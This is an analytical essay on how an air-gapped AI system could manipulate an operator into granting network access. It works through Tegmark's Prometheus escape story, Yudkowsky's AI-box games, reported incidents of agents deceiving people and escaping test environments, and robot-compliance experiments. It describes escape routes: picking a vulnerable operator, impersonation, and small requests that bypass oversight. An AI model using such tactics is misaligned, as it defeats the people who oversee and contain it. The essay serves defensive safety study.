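# How an AI system could manipulate one of its operators into granting it network access

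## Why the people around an isolated AI system are part of its security

Running an AI system on hardware with no connection to outside networks can limit the harm it does. The system cannot send data to other computers, copy itself to them or attack them. But it can still exchange messages with the people who run it, some of whom have the authority to connect it. To reach a network, the system could either look for a flaw in the technical barrier or get one of those people to connect it.

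People in AI safety have long worried that an isolated system could escape by manipulating the people around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, often met people who proposed to build a powerful system and keep it isolated. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, gives the standard reply: "Humans are not secure systems." The physicist Max Tegmark later turned the idea into fiction in his book *Life 3.0*, which features an AI called Prometheus. Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark expects Prometheus to get loose sooner or later.

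The people Yudkowsky was arguing with found it hard to imagine any words that could undo a decision they had firmly made beforehand. He answered that a person who cannot think of a convincing argument has only failed to find one so far. That is fair, but it does not show that such an argument exists, and his claim was about a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. An AI system might not need superhuman eloquence to manipulate its own staff, since fraudsters talk employees into handing over passwords without it.

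### What isolation protects against

Security engineers call this kind of isolation an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines the term as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under a person's control. Its example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with someone carrying a disk from one to the other. An air gap keeps out attacks that travel over networks, including ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what a person types (TechTarget, *air gap (air gapping)*). It also leaves a program on the isolated machine with no network route out.

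The definition of an air gap includes the person who carries data across it on a disk. The entry for *logical perimeter* in the official security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, puts people inside the boundary even more explicitly. It defines a system's perimeter to include everyone who receives the system's output without a reliable review by an appropriate human authority, and it calls the place where that review happens the air gap. An air gap around an AI system would then be only as good as the judgement of whoever reviews the system's output.

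People have breached air gaps even without an AI persuading them to. ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping* recounts how a USB drive carried the Stuxnet virus to the Iranian centrifuges it attacked, and concludes that isolation cannot protect a system from insiders' mistakes. AI developers have made such mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

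An air gap fails completely when an operator connects the system on purpose, because the gap is only an absence of wiring, with no further barrier behind it. Controls built to stop outsiders don't block the operator, who is authorised and able to make the connection. Shirey calls this an inside attack, in which someone with legitimate access uses it in a way that the party who granted it did not approve. An operator deceived by an AI system fits this description even when acting in good faith.

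Some systems have escaped isolation by technical means alone. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. Defending against such escapes requires better engineering, but even with flawless engineering, a system could still try to manipulate an operator into giving it network access.

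### Operators, gatekeepers and agents

An operator is anyone on the team running, testing or maintaining an AI system who has some authority over its connections. The word covers more people than "administrator", which in the definitions Shirey collects means someone formally responsible for configuring or maintaining a system. A researcher who can change a test's settings is also an operator, whatever their job title.

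A gatekeeper is the person who must approve before anyone grants access or accepts code. The word comes from Yudkowsky's role-play games, in which one player played an AI and tried to persuade the other to let it out. The operator may also be the gatekeeper, and in a small team probably is. But a gatekeeper can also be someone unfamiliar with the AI system, such as the maintainer of a public software project, who decides which changes enter the project and may not know that an AI model wrote the one under review.

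Network access means any connection through which a system can reach computers outside the environment its operators gave it. NIST's definition of *network access* includes access by a user or by a process acting on a user's behalf. The second case is important for AI systems because an operator who lets a system work through the operator's own account has given it network access, even if the physical connections haven't changed.

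An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent on an open network can look people up and write to them. Behind an air gap, its tools work only on the machine it runs on, so it can reach anything beyond that machine only through its exchanges with operators.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or information, without breaking the technical protection. The attacker typically poses as someone the target trusts. According to TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks?*, many attacks depend on the target's willingness to help or fear of punishment, traits that employers otherwise tend to value or rely on.

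Official definitions of social engineering vary in breadth. The narrowest in NIST's entry *social engineering* concern tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. Others in the same entry include gaining unauthorised access by winning a person's confidence. SNIA's *social engineering*, an entry in a data-storage industry association's dictionary, reproduces a still wider definition from an international standard, which covers manipulating people into performing actions. This widest definition fits the case of an isolated AI system, because an operator can connect the system to a network without revealing anything.

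An AI system can try to influence an operator without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is one form of manipulation. The paper treats coercion separately because it forcibly restricts a person's choices. Social engineering can involve either, since a false story is manipulation and a threat may be closer to coercion.

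Secrecy is common in manipulation but is a poor test for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a rough measure that sometimes misleads. For example, people can know that someone is flattering them and still give in.

The distinction between manipulation and honest persuasion matters less than one might expect to the organisation that runs the system. If a system makes an honest, well-reasoned case for a network connection and an operator responds by making the connection without permission, the isolation has failed even though nobody was manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm in the process of manipulation, which is present even when the attempt fails, from the harm in its outcome. Someone judging an AI model's conduct has reason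 to care about both, but a security team has to care about the outcome however it came about. Training staff to spot dishonest messages can therefore only be part of the defence.

### Whose aims the deception serves

Accounts of "AI deceiving people" run together events with quite different causes.

Often the deceiver is a person using an AI system as a tool, who might have a model write a false message to an organisation's staff or imitate a colleague's voice. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report classes manipulation as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. Frauds of this kind are good evidence about how staff come to believe a false identity, but they don't show that an AI system would attempt one unless somebody directed it to.

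In other cases, a system deceives people because doing so helps with a task it was given. The clearest recorded example is from July 2026, when an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The testers had already deliberately given the agent internet access. Its task, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. A follow-up study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, supports the view that the model's reasoning justified its approach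 to the task even though the evidence did not.

A system might also deceive its staff to pursue aims that nobody gave it and that persist from one task to the next, such as staying in operation. Stories about escaping AI usually depict this case, but it is the least documented. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) refers to earlier experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Because those scenarios were constructed, they are limited evidence that a model would form such an aim in ordinary use.

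We can speak of a system's aims or intentions without assuming it has a mind like a person's. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses a minimal definition of intent, under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. By that standard, an agent that lies to finish its task and one that lies to stay in operation both lie intentionally. Their objectives have different origins, but neither need have come from the designers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable tool for measuring it, so it does not rule out that systems learn to manipulate without anyone intending it.

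An operator who receives a deceptive message cannot tell which of these causes produced it, but the cause matters for prevention. Specifying tasks better should reduce deception that serves a task, though perhaps not by enough. AISI found that faulty instructions had made some of its runs harder, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the problem as intended. A system with aims of its own would have no reason to stop deceiving when the task became easier. The two causes can also be hard to separate. For example, a system in the middle of a long task might resist shutdown only because it would end the task.

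### Five conditions

For an AI system to gain network access by manipulating an operator, five things have to be true.

1. The system acts to gain access.
2. It can reach a person who is able to grant access, and it knows something about that person.
3. The person comes to trust the system, or an identity that the system presents.
4. The person acts on that trust.
5. No one else has to agree.

Since all five conditions must hold together, the scenario can be no more likely than the least likely of them. The conditions are not independent, because knowing a person makes it easier to win their trust, and a system that can try repeatedly, or with several operators, is more likely to succeed than it would be in a single attempt. Therefore, multiplying a rate of compliance from one experiment by a rate of deception from another would not give a meaningful probability.

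Evidence about human gullibility cannot show whether an AI system would try to gain network access. Tegmark's story and Yudkowsky's games both assume that it would. The relevant evidence is how real agents behave, and so far most of it bears only indirectly on the question. AISI's agent deceived people when it was already online, and OpenAI's models got online by technical means.

An AI system that talks to its operators all day can easily reach them, but what it could know about them is less certain. An isolated system cannot look up a person's history, so it would have to learn about them from its training data, from files on the machine or from what people tell it. Research on emotional attachment to chatbots bears on how much people confide in them. Research on spear phishing, the writing of deceptive messages for one particular recipient, shows what an attacker can do with such details.

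Trust has the largest literature of the five. It includes studies of overtrust, in which people rely on a machine more than its reliability or purpose warrants, and of emotional reliance, an attachment strong enough to affect a person's wellbeing or decisions. Impersonation frauds are also relevant, because the victims trusted a person who was not there. Most of this evidence comes from people who had no duty to guard anything. Operators have that duty, which may make them more suspicious. They also spend far longer with the system than laboratory participants do.

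An AI system remains isolated if an operator trusts it but doesn't act on that trust. The most useful persuasion experiments therefore record what people do afterwards as well as what they say they believe. Real frauds are also informative because the victims acted on their trust by sending money.

The last condition depends on how an organisation arranges its work, so the organisation can change it without knowing the model's aims or the operator's character. Two-person approval, under which an action takes effect only when two authorised people have each agreed to it, removes the condition as long as both people really check. AISI's report gives a reason not to rely on individual alertness. In several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. In a later account of the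 incident, AISI (2026) set the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. Applied to staff, that standard would require isolation to hold even after a system has won over one of its operators.

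## The published scenario and the role-play games that tested the idea

People first used fiction and role-play to examine how an AI system might manipulate its operators, long before any system could attempt it. Tegmark wrote a detailed story of one such escape, and Yudkowsky ran games in which people tried to resist a person playing the AI. Neither involved an actual AI system. The games are better evidence because the people in them decided for themselves how to respond, while Tegmark chose how his operator would react.

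### The Prometheus episode

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a company team called the Omegas that builds Prometheus and uses it to gain wealth and power. In the book's prelude, which Nautilus published, Prometheus still lags far behind humans in many areas, including social skills. By the fourth chapter it is superintelligent, and Tegmark asks whether it would stay under its makers' control.

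The Omegas keep Prometheus in a building that blocks all wireless signals, and they communicate with it through an interface terminal. A strict protocol forbids them to tell it anything about themselves or their workplace. But they have loaded much of the world's data onto its storage, and Prometheus works out who they are from this data. It picks Steve, a junior member whose wife has recently died in a traffic accident, as the easiest to manipulate. His wife was a writer with a large online presence, so Prometheus has plenty of material to use in imitating her.

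One night, while Steve is doing routine service work, his wife appears on the terminal's screen and tells him that Prometheus has brought her back. She asks him to confirm who he is, and he types one word. She then begs him to turn on the camera. Steve knows this is a worse breach of the protocol, but it feels harmless, so he does it. The simulation knows little about the marriage at first and improves by watching how he reacts. By the time he goes home, he believes she really is his wife and needs his help to recover her memories, and they have agreed to tell nobody.

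The next night Steve brings in her old laptop and connects it to the terminal so she can read her emails and diaries. He sees little danger, since the laptop is offline and no signal can leave the building. But Prometheus puts hidden software on it. When Steve opens the laptop at home to watch a video message from her, the software gets onto the internet, even though he has switched off his wireless network. It then breaks into the terminal from outside and gives Prometheus unrestricted access.

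Steve confirms his name, turns on a camera and plugs in a laptop without ever deciding to release Prometheus, which then escapes through a technical attack. Training him to refuse requests for internet access would not have helped, because the simulated wife never asked for it.

### What the episode takes for granted

All five conditions for this kind of escape hold in the story, some of them only because Tegmark set things up that way.

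He does argue for the first, that the system would try to get out. Suppose, he writes, that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. You would probably try to escape even if you shared their goal, because their supervision slows you down. Tegmark credits this line of reasoning to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others. It requires a system that pursues one distant goal over a long period and treats human supervision as an obstacle, whether or not Prometheus resents its confinement. A system whose goal included staying under supervision would not have this reason to leave.

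The Omegas are meant to let nothing out of Prometheus's isolated machine, but they have put an enormous amount of personal information on it. Prometheus can find and study Steve only because it has this information. Training on the public web does not give a present-day language model a searchable archive like this, so it would probably know little about a junior employee. An organisation could make this part of the story much harder to repeat by limiting what it stores on the isolated machine.

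Steve's trust depends on an imitation of his dead wife good enough to convince him over hours of conversation. Simulations of dead people already exist as products, but their users know what they are using. Tegmark also gives Prometheus a long record of good behaviour. It had never asked for anything the protocol forbade, and the team had relaxed. This part of the story needs no advanced technology, since people who work with a system every day without trouble may well become less careful.

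He then acts on that trust in steps, none of which looks to him like a breakout. This is probably the most realistic part of the episode, because an operator who is firmly resolved never to connect the system to a network may still not recognise a smaller request as a step towards doing so.

Finally, Steve can act without anyone else's agreement. The protocol forbids what he does, but nothing enforces it. Tegmark suggests that the Omegas could have required two people at the terminal, recorded everything and disabled every form of communication except typing. He doubts that this would be enough, because a system with superhuman persuasion might win over a whole group. But if the system were less persuasive than Prometheus, a colleague sitting beside Steve would have made his secret meetings very difficult.

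The chapter also imagines escapes through software flaws and through outsiders who have never met the Omegas, and Tegmark expects that the best strategies would be ones no human can think of. Impett calls the larger Prometheus story "Asimov-esque". Like other fiction, it can show that a series of events is coherent and draw attention to a gap such as the unsupervised night shift, but it is not evidence of how often a real operator in Steve's position would type that first word.

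### Bostrom on the value of persuasion

Bostrom, a philosopher, had made the general argument three years earlier in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six abilities that would give an AI system great strategic power if it far exceeded humans in them: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. Social manipulation would be especially useful to a confined system, which could use it to persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. Once free, the system could also use it to recruit people with resources it lacks.

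A confined system may be very good at research or at making money, but it needs either people or a technical flaw to use those abilities outside. Its skill at social manipulation and hacking could therefore determine whether its other abilities matter.

This argument shows how useful such an ability would be to a system that had it. It doesn't establish whether any system will have it, or whether there is a point beyond which greater intelligence no longer helps to persuade a person who has decided to refuse. Bostrom was writing about systems far beyond human ability, while the role-play games tested only a human persuader.

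### The rules of the AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky began offering to play the AI against people who doubted that talk alone could make them release one. The AI player and the doubter, called the gatekeeper, talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may step out of character and may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may lie, and may threaten or promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The players report the result but keep the conversation secret.

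Some of the rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for a disease as proof of good intentions has to accept that the AI has supplied one.

The definition of winning, by contrast, makes the games much harder for the AI than the scenario. *AI-box experiment*, a sceptical article on the website RationalWiki, quotes the rule that tricking a gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. Nor does it count if the gatekeeper gives the AI a restricted internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Prometheus would have lost under these rules, since Steve only plugged in a laptop. A gatekeeper could therefore win a game while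 making a concession that would be disastrous in real life.

### Results and players' reflections

Yudkowsky won his first two games, against gatekeepers who would have received $10 and $20 for holding out. Other people then offered much larger stakes. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports that he played three more games, after checking that these gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said almost nothing about his methods except that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way".

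In 2013 a member of the online forum LessWrong who writes as Tuxedage began playing the game. After losing once as the AI, Tuxedage reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic, and one as the gatekeeper, by holding out. Tuxedage lost twice more as the AI within the month and describes those losses at length in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. A later line in that post gives a total of three wins and three losses, which must include at least one game not described there.

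In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described losing to a housemate called Ra. The table lists the games in which these three persuaders played the AI.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three challengers | Up to $5,000 | Released once, then held twice |
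| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | – | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 in total if released | Held, after 2.5 hours |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 in total if released | Held, after 5 hours |
| Early 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released, after about 4 hours |

The gatekeepers who held out differed in how close they came to giving in. Russell Wallace, who beat Yudkowsky, treated release as a serious question but was never on the verge of agreeing to it, according to a remark quoted in *AI-box experiment*. Alexei came close to losing more than once. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent recognised what was happening only just in time, and thought that reading Tuxedage's earlier posts about the game had probably made the difference. This slightly supports warning people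 in advance about how others have been manipulated.

Neither side predicted the results well. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1%, while Tuxedage estimated 90% and 85% for the two games. Both gatekeepers won, but both thought afterwards that Tuxedage would beat an average person most of the time. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how easily one could be persuaded. Datawitch had been just as sure of winning and took the result as a warning about manipulation by other people, apart from AI.

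Tuxedage had met Alexei before their game and relied on a mistaken impression of his personality. Prometheus judges Steve correctly in the scenario, but a real system could know a good deal about an operator and still misjudge what would influence them.

*Gatekeeper Victory* is another AI player's account of losing after preparing a new strategy for the game. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and described the exceptions as statistical anomalies. Players on both sides agreed that a release was unusual but disagreed about how much it mattered that releases happened at all.

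### What the secret transcripts leave out

Nobody can examine the conversations in which gatekeepers gave in. *AI-box experiment* objects that this secrecy goes against scientific method. A commenter on Datawitch's report pointed out that an AI player could have secretly paid the gatekeeper, or that a gatekeeper could have agreed to report a release so that people would take the danger of AI more seriously.

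Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, said he kept the transcripts private because each reader would decide that the argument would not have worked on them and would go on believing that nothing could. Ra's reason, given in the discussion of the 2024 game, was that the players would have spoken differently if they had expected to publish. Tuxedage tried to partly answer the objection to secrecy by having other people check the logs. MixedNuts, the gatekeeper from the first game, read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed to Tuxedage's readers that nobody had broken the rules. Alexei did the same for the game with the anonymous player.

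These checks make invention less likely, but a deal that the players made elsewhere would not appear in a log, and the people checking were recent opponents from the same forum. Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy is fair if the aim is to shake people's confidence in themselves. For someone designing safeguards, though, the secrecy removes most of the games' value, because knowing that a gatekeeper gave in, but not why, does not help them decide what to change. Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

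### Who chose to play

All the players in these games were volunteers, and most were already interested in the dangers of AI. *AI-box experiment* claims that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. If so, he may have won because his opponents' shared beliefs made a certain kind of argument persuasive, and the same arguments might not persuade other people.

Yudkowsky was looking for people who were certain that no AI could talk them into releasing it. McFadzean had said before the game that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to persuade him. Testing such a claim requires playing against people who make it, and a single loss is enough to refute it. Yudkowsky thought that his later, wealthier challengers were merely curious, so their games tested the claim less directly. Tuxedage admitted that most of the 2013 games missed the point in the same way,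 since the gatekeepers already believed that a real AI could beat them.

The selection matters much more if we want to know how often gatekeepers give in. The table shows five releases in ten games, but we can't infer from this what would happen with ten ordinary operators. People are more likely to write about a surprising loss than about two uneventful hours of saying no. One commenter on Datawitch's report, who had won as a gatekeeper without publishing the result, raised this worry. Others offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI.

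Still, people who work at AI companies probably resemble these players more than they resemble the general public. Many employees are interested in arguments about AI and have thought about what an AI system might deserve or achieve. If such interests make a gatekeeper easier to persuade, the companies most likely to build a dangerous system may also employ many susceptible people. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the results just because the players were enthusiasts.

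### Human persuaders and imaginary consequences

A human played the AI in every game. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a person could win, a superintelligence certainly could. That argument holds if the system is better than a skilled human persuader in every respect that counts, but it is weaker for a system that is better in some respects and worse in others. Ra had lived with Datawitch, an advantage few AI systems would have. On the other hand, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both found the game so distressing that they became unwilling to continue, whereas a model can run the same conversation a thousand times without comparable distress.

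In related experiments, researchers have since replaced one or both of the humans with language models. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models could out-persuade people who were paid to persuade, although its participants were not guarding anything. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) used language models as both prisoner and guard. Unlike the original games, such experiments can be repeated at will and their transcripts examined. But a model playing the guard cannot show how a tired or lonely human operator would respond. A closer test of the scenario would have a current model try to persuade trained staff, and would count small concessions as well as a full release.

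The gatekeepers were also pretending. Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would harm nobody, and several commenters asked what anyone could learn from such a decision about a real one. Datawitch replied that the imaginary stakes make it easier to give in, but that everything else about the game makes it easier to hold out. A gatekeeper in the game has to resist a human for two hours, while an operator might have to resist a superintelligence every working day. Datawitch claimed only that a win by a player with these disadvantages is weak evidence that a real system could do it, not that the differences cancel out.

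Real consequences could sometimes weaken a gatekeeper's resolve. A participant in the discussion *AI Box Role Plays* observed that a role-player who wants to win can ignore whatever happens in the story. A real gatekeeper might open the box if that seemed better than keeping it closed, for example because they believed the system could cure a relative's illness. A game played for $20 leaves out both this motive and the fear of causing a disaster.

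The money at stake offers a rough check on whether outside incentives help. Four of the five releases happened with $40 or less at stake, and the gatekeeper held out in all but one of Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's games for larger sums. This fits the idea that a gatekeeper who stands to lose something personally is harder to persuade. But there are only a handful of games, and the high-stakes players differed in more than money. Alexei, for example, had negotiated a rule change that let him decide what was true in the story, and he believed he would have lost without it. That rule is closer to real life, where an operator can check a system's claims about the world instead of having to accept them.

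### A gatekeeper on their own

The ban on consulting anyone may be the least realistic rule. An operator who receives a strange request can ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding, and most organisations would expect them to. One commenter on Datawitch's report compared the game to a prison, where inmates have strong reasons to talk their way past the staff but almost never succeed. Another replied with recent examples of escapes, though in none of them had a guard agreed to open the door. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners are not superintelligent. But prison officers also work in teams, behind several locked doors, so their individual willpower is probably not the main reason inmates fail.

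Yudkowsky could answer that he was testing a proposal people had made to him, in which a system talks to its programmers and they decide when it is safe. If any one of them can release it, the system needs to win over only one. He also suggested variants of the game with a committee of gatekeepers. Tegmark's worry about group defection suggests that a sufficiently persuasive system might win over a committee too.

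That defence is reasonable, but it limits what we can learn from the games. They show that letting one person decide alone is risky, even against a human persuader. They provide no evidence that a second person would fail to help, because the rules never allowed one. The Prometheus episode is more instructive because Steve was free to talk to his colleagues, and the simulated wife had to persuade him not to. A real system would also have to isolate the gatekeeper, which the rules of the games do for the AI player, and an organisation can teach its staff to report requests for secrecy.

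Giving an operator time to reconsider might matter as much as getting a second opinion. Under the standard rules, the AI player can keep going for as long as the gatekeeper stays in the conversation. Alexei had to leave as soon as the time was up, and Tuxedage thought a longer game might well have ended in a release. SoundLogic, who did release the AI, was unsure right afterwards whether that was the right decision. Later, in the discussion of Tuxedage's report, SoundLogic said that on reflection it was not, and described having gone through a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out. The phase lasted a good while, so a pause of a few minutes might not have been enough, but it did pass. A real operator who changed their mind that late would already have given the AI network access.

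## Why people comply with requests from machines

In Tegmark's story, Steve complies with the machine's requests because he thinks it is his wife. People also comply when they know they are dealing with a machine. In experiments, they have opened locked doors for robots and followed a robot away from a marked exit during a fire alarm. Software developers now approve requests from AI models throughout the working day, often without reading them closely.

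### Trust, overtrust and automation bias

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. By "agent" they mean any person or machine acting on someone's behalf. Those two conditions matter because someone who can check everything, or has nothing to lose, doesn't need to trust.

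On this definition, trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. The two usually go together, but workload, lack of time and low confidence in one's own judgement also affect reliance. A busy operator might therefore act on a system's request without trusting the system much.

Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust, or trust beyond what a machine can do. Its navigation system failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can also extend their trust in a machine from one task to another without good reason. An operator may have good reason to trust a system's code, but that does not justify trusting its opinion on whether it needs a network connection.

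The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator who connected a system to the network because it wrongly reported needing an update would make an error of commission.

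Both errors are more likely when people have a heavy workload or when the machine has a good record, since checking a machine that is nearly always right seems like wasted effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias by the way people divide limited attention between tasks. People can easily neglect to watch a reliable system when other tasks are more pressing.

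People may also question a machine's motives less than those of a stranger who asks for access. *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance* suggests that people may comply with robots because they see them as having no interests of their own. That assumption is reasonable for a ship's navigation system, but much less safe for an AI model that can plan or any machine that somebody else controls.

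### Robots at locked doors

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested whether people would let a robot into a building it had no right to enter. They put a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, outside locked dormitories at Harvard University, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at the entrances told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who had got in that way.

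The experiment included 72 trials with 108 people. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then gave the robot a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, and 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Groups let it in at about the same rate as before, in 8 of 10 trials.

The cookies gave the robot an obvious purpose, though they did not prove that it was authorised to enter. Many people who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for, but nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason for their decision. An AI system doing ordinary technical work would usually have a plausible purpose for a network connection.

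Most people who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb helped it anyway. People helped in 13 of the 15 trials where somebody raised the possibility, either during the encounter or in the interview afterwards, compared with 29 of the 57 trials where nobody did. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078), and some participants may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns.

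Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as believing that the robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk. That seems wrong for people who suspected a bomb and still held the door, since they complied without trusting the robot. The researchers suggest that participants assumed someone else would deal with the danger, because the dormitories had staff and security guards. Teaching people to recognise a threat would not help much if they already recognise it and leave it to others.

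The groups' behaviour suggests that a colleague might not have stopped Steve. When people arrive at a door together, each can leave the decision to the others, so a second operator may add little protection unless both have to decide separately.

*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test at an office building in Ghent, run jointly by Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone into the secured area. A humanoid robot asked 20 people to hold the door. Eight did, four challenged it and eight ignored it. When it returned at lunchtime posing as a pizza courier, about a dozen people met it, and all of them let it in.

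The Ghent team also had the robot make small talk with five people who believed they were assessing its Dutch. It drew out roughly one personal detail a minute, of the kind used to reset passwords. According to Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019), this worked with all but one participant. In a third test, four people recruited at a library followed the robot's instructions as supposed trainees for an office cleaning job. All four plugged a stray USB stick into a computer, and three opened a sealed envelope.

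Four and five people are too few to support a percentage. Wolfert and colleagues also warn that the four trainees may have been obeying the experimenter, with the robot as a stand-in. The USB test is still the closest of these to the danger for an isolated system, because Stuxnet and Prometheus both crossed an air gap on a device that someone had plugged in.

### Following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people become less willing to follow a robot after seeing it make mistakes. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a meeting room, but for some of them it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back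 of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. The researchers tested another 16 people with more blatant failures. Of the 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit, according to R&D World. Some people obeyed the robot even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

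Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that people complied with a robot because it became an authority figure under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. If this explanation is right, knowing about a system's past errors might protect an operator in ordinary conditions but not in a crisis.

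People may comply with a robot simply because they haven't noticed an alternative. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (2022), point out that only a third of Robinette's participants noticed the doorway they had entered through. The others were not choosing the robot over a better exit. Other people's behaviour can outweigh a robot's advice. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) refers to simulations in which evacuees often followed the crowd instead.

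Washburn and colleagues also argue that volunteers comply because they have already agreed to take part in a study, and one agreement makes the next more likely. In their experiment, students followed a delivery robot around a university library until it stopped at an emergency exit. None of them opened the door. In the trials where the robot bumped into the door, all three people present thought it was malfunctioning.

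This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the robot beeped but never asked anyone to open the door. The argument about volunteers is a fair criticism of the evacuation study and the USB test. It cannot explain how people behaved at the locked doors at Harvard and in Ghent, because they had not agreed to anything when the robot spoke to them.

None of these experiments involved anyone like a trained operator guarding an AI system. Most participants were students, the encounters lasted minutes, and the robots were a novelty; one student let the robot in only to share the video. An operator has rules to follow and time to check a request, but training and duty are not a complete defence. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Those agents were human, and the tests took place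 around 1999, when airport security was laxer.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents provide evidence of how people respond to machines' requests at work. These agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask permission before certain actions. The developer then makes much the same decision as the operator of an isolated system, sometimes including whether the model may use the internet. Because these agents usually aren't trying to manipulate anyone, the evidence shows how carefully people check requests, not how well they resist deception.

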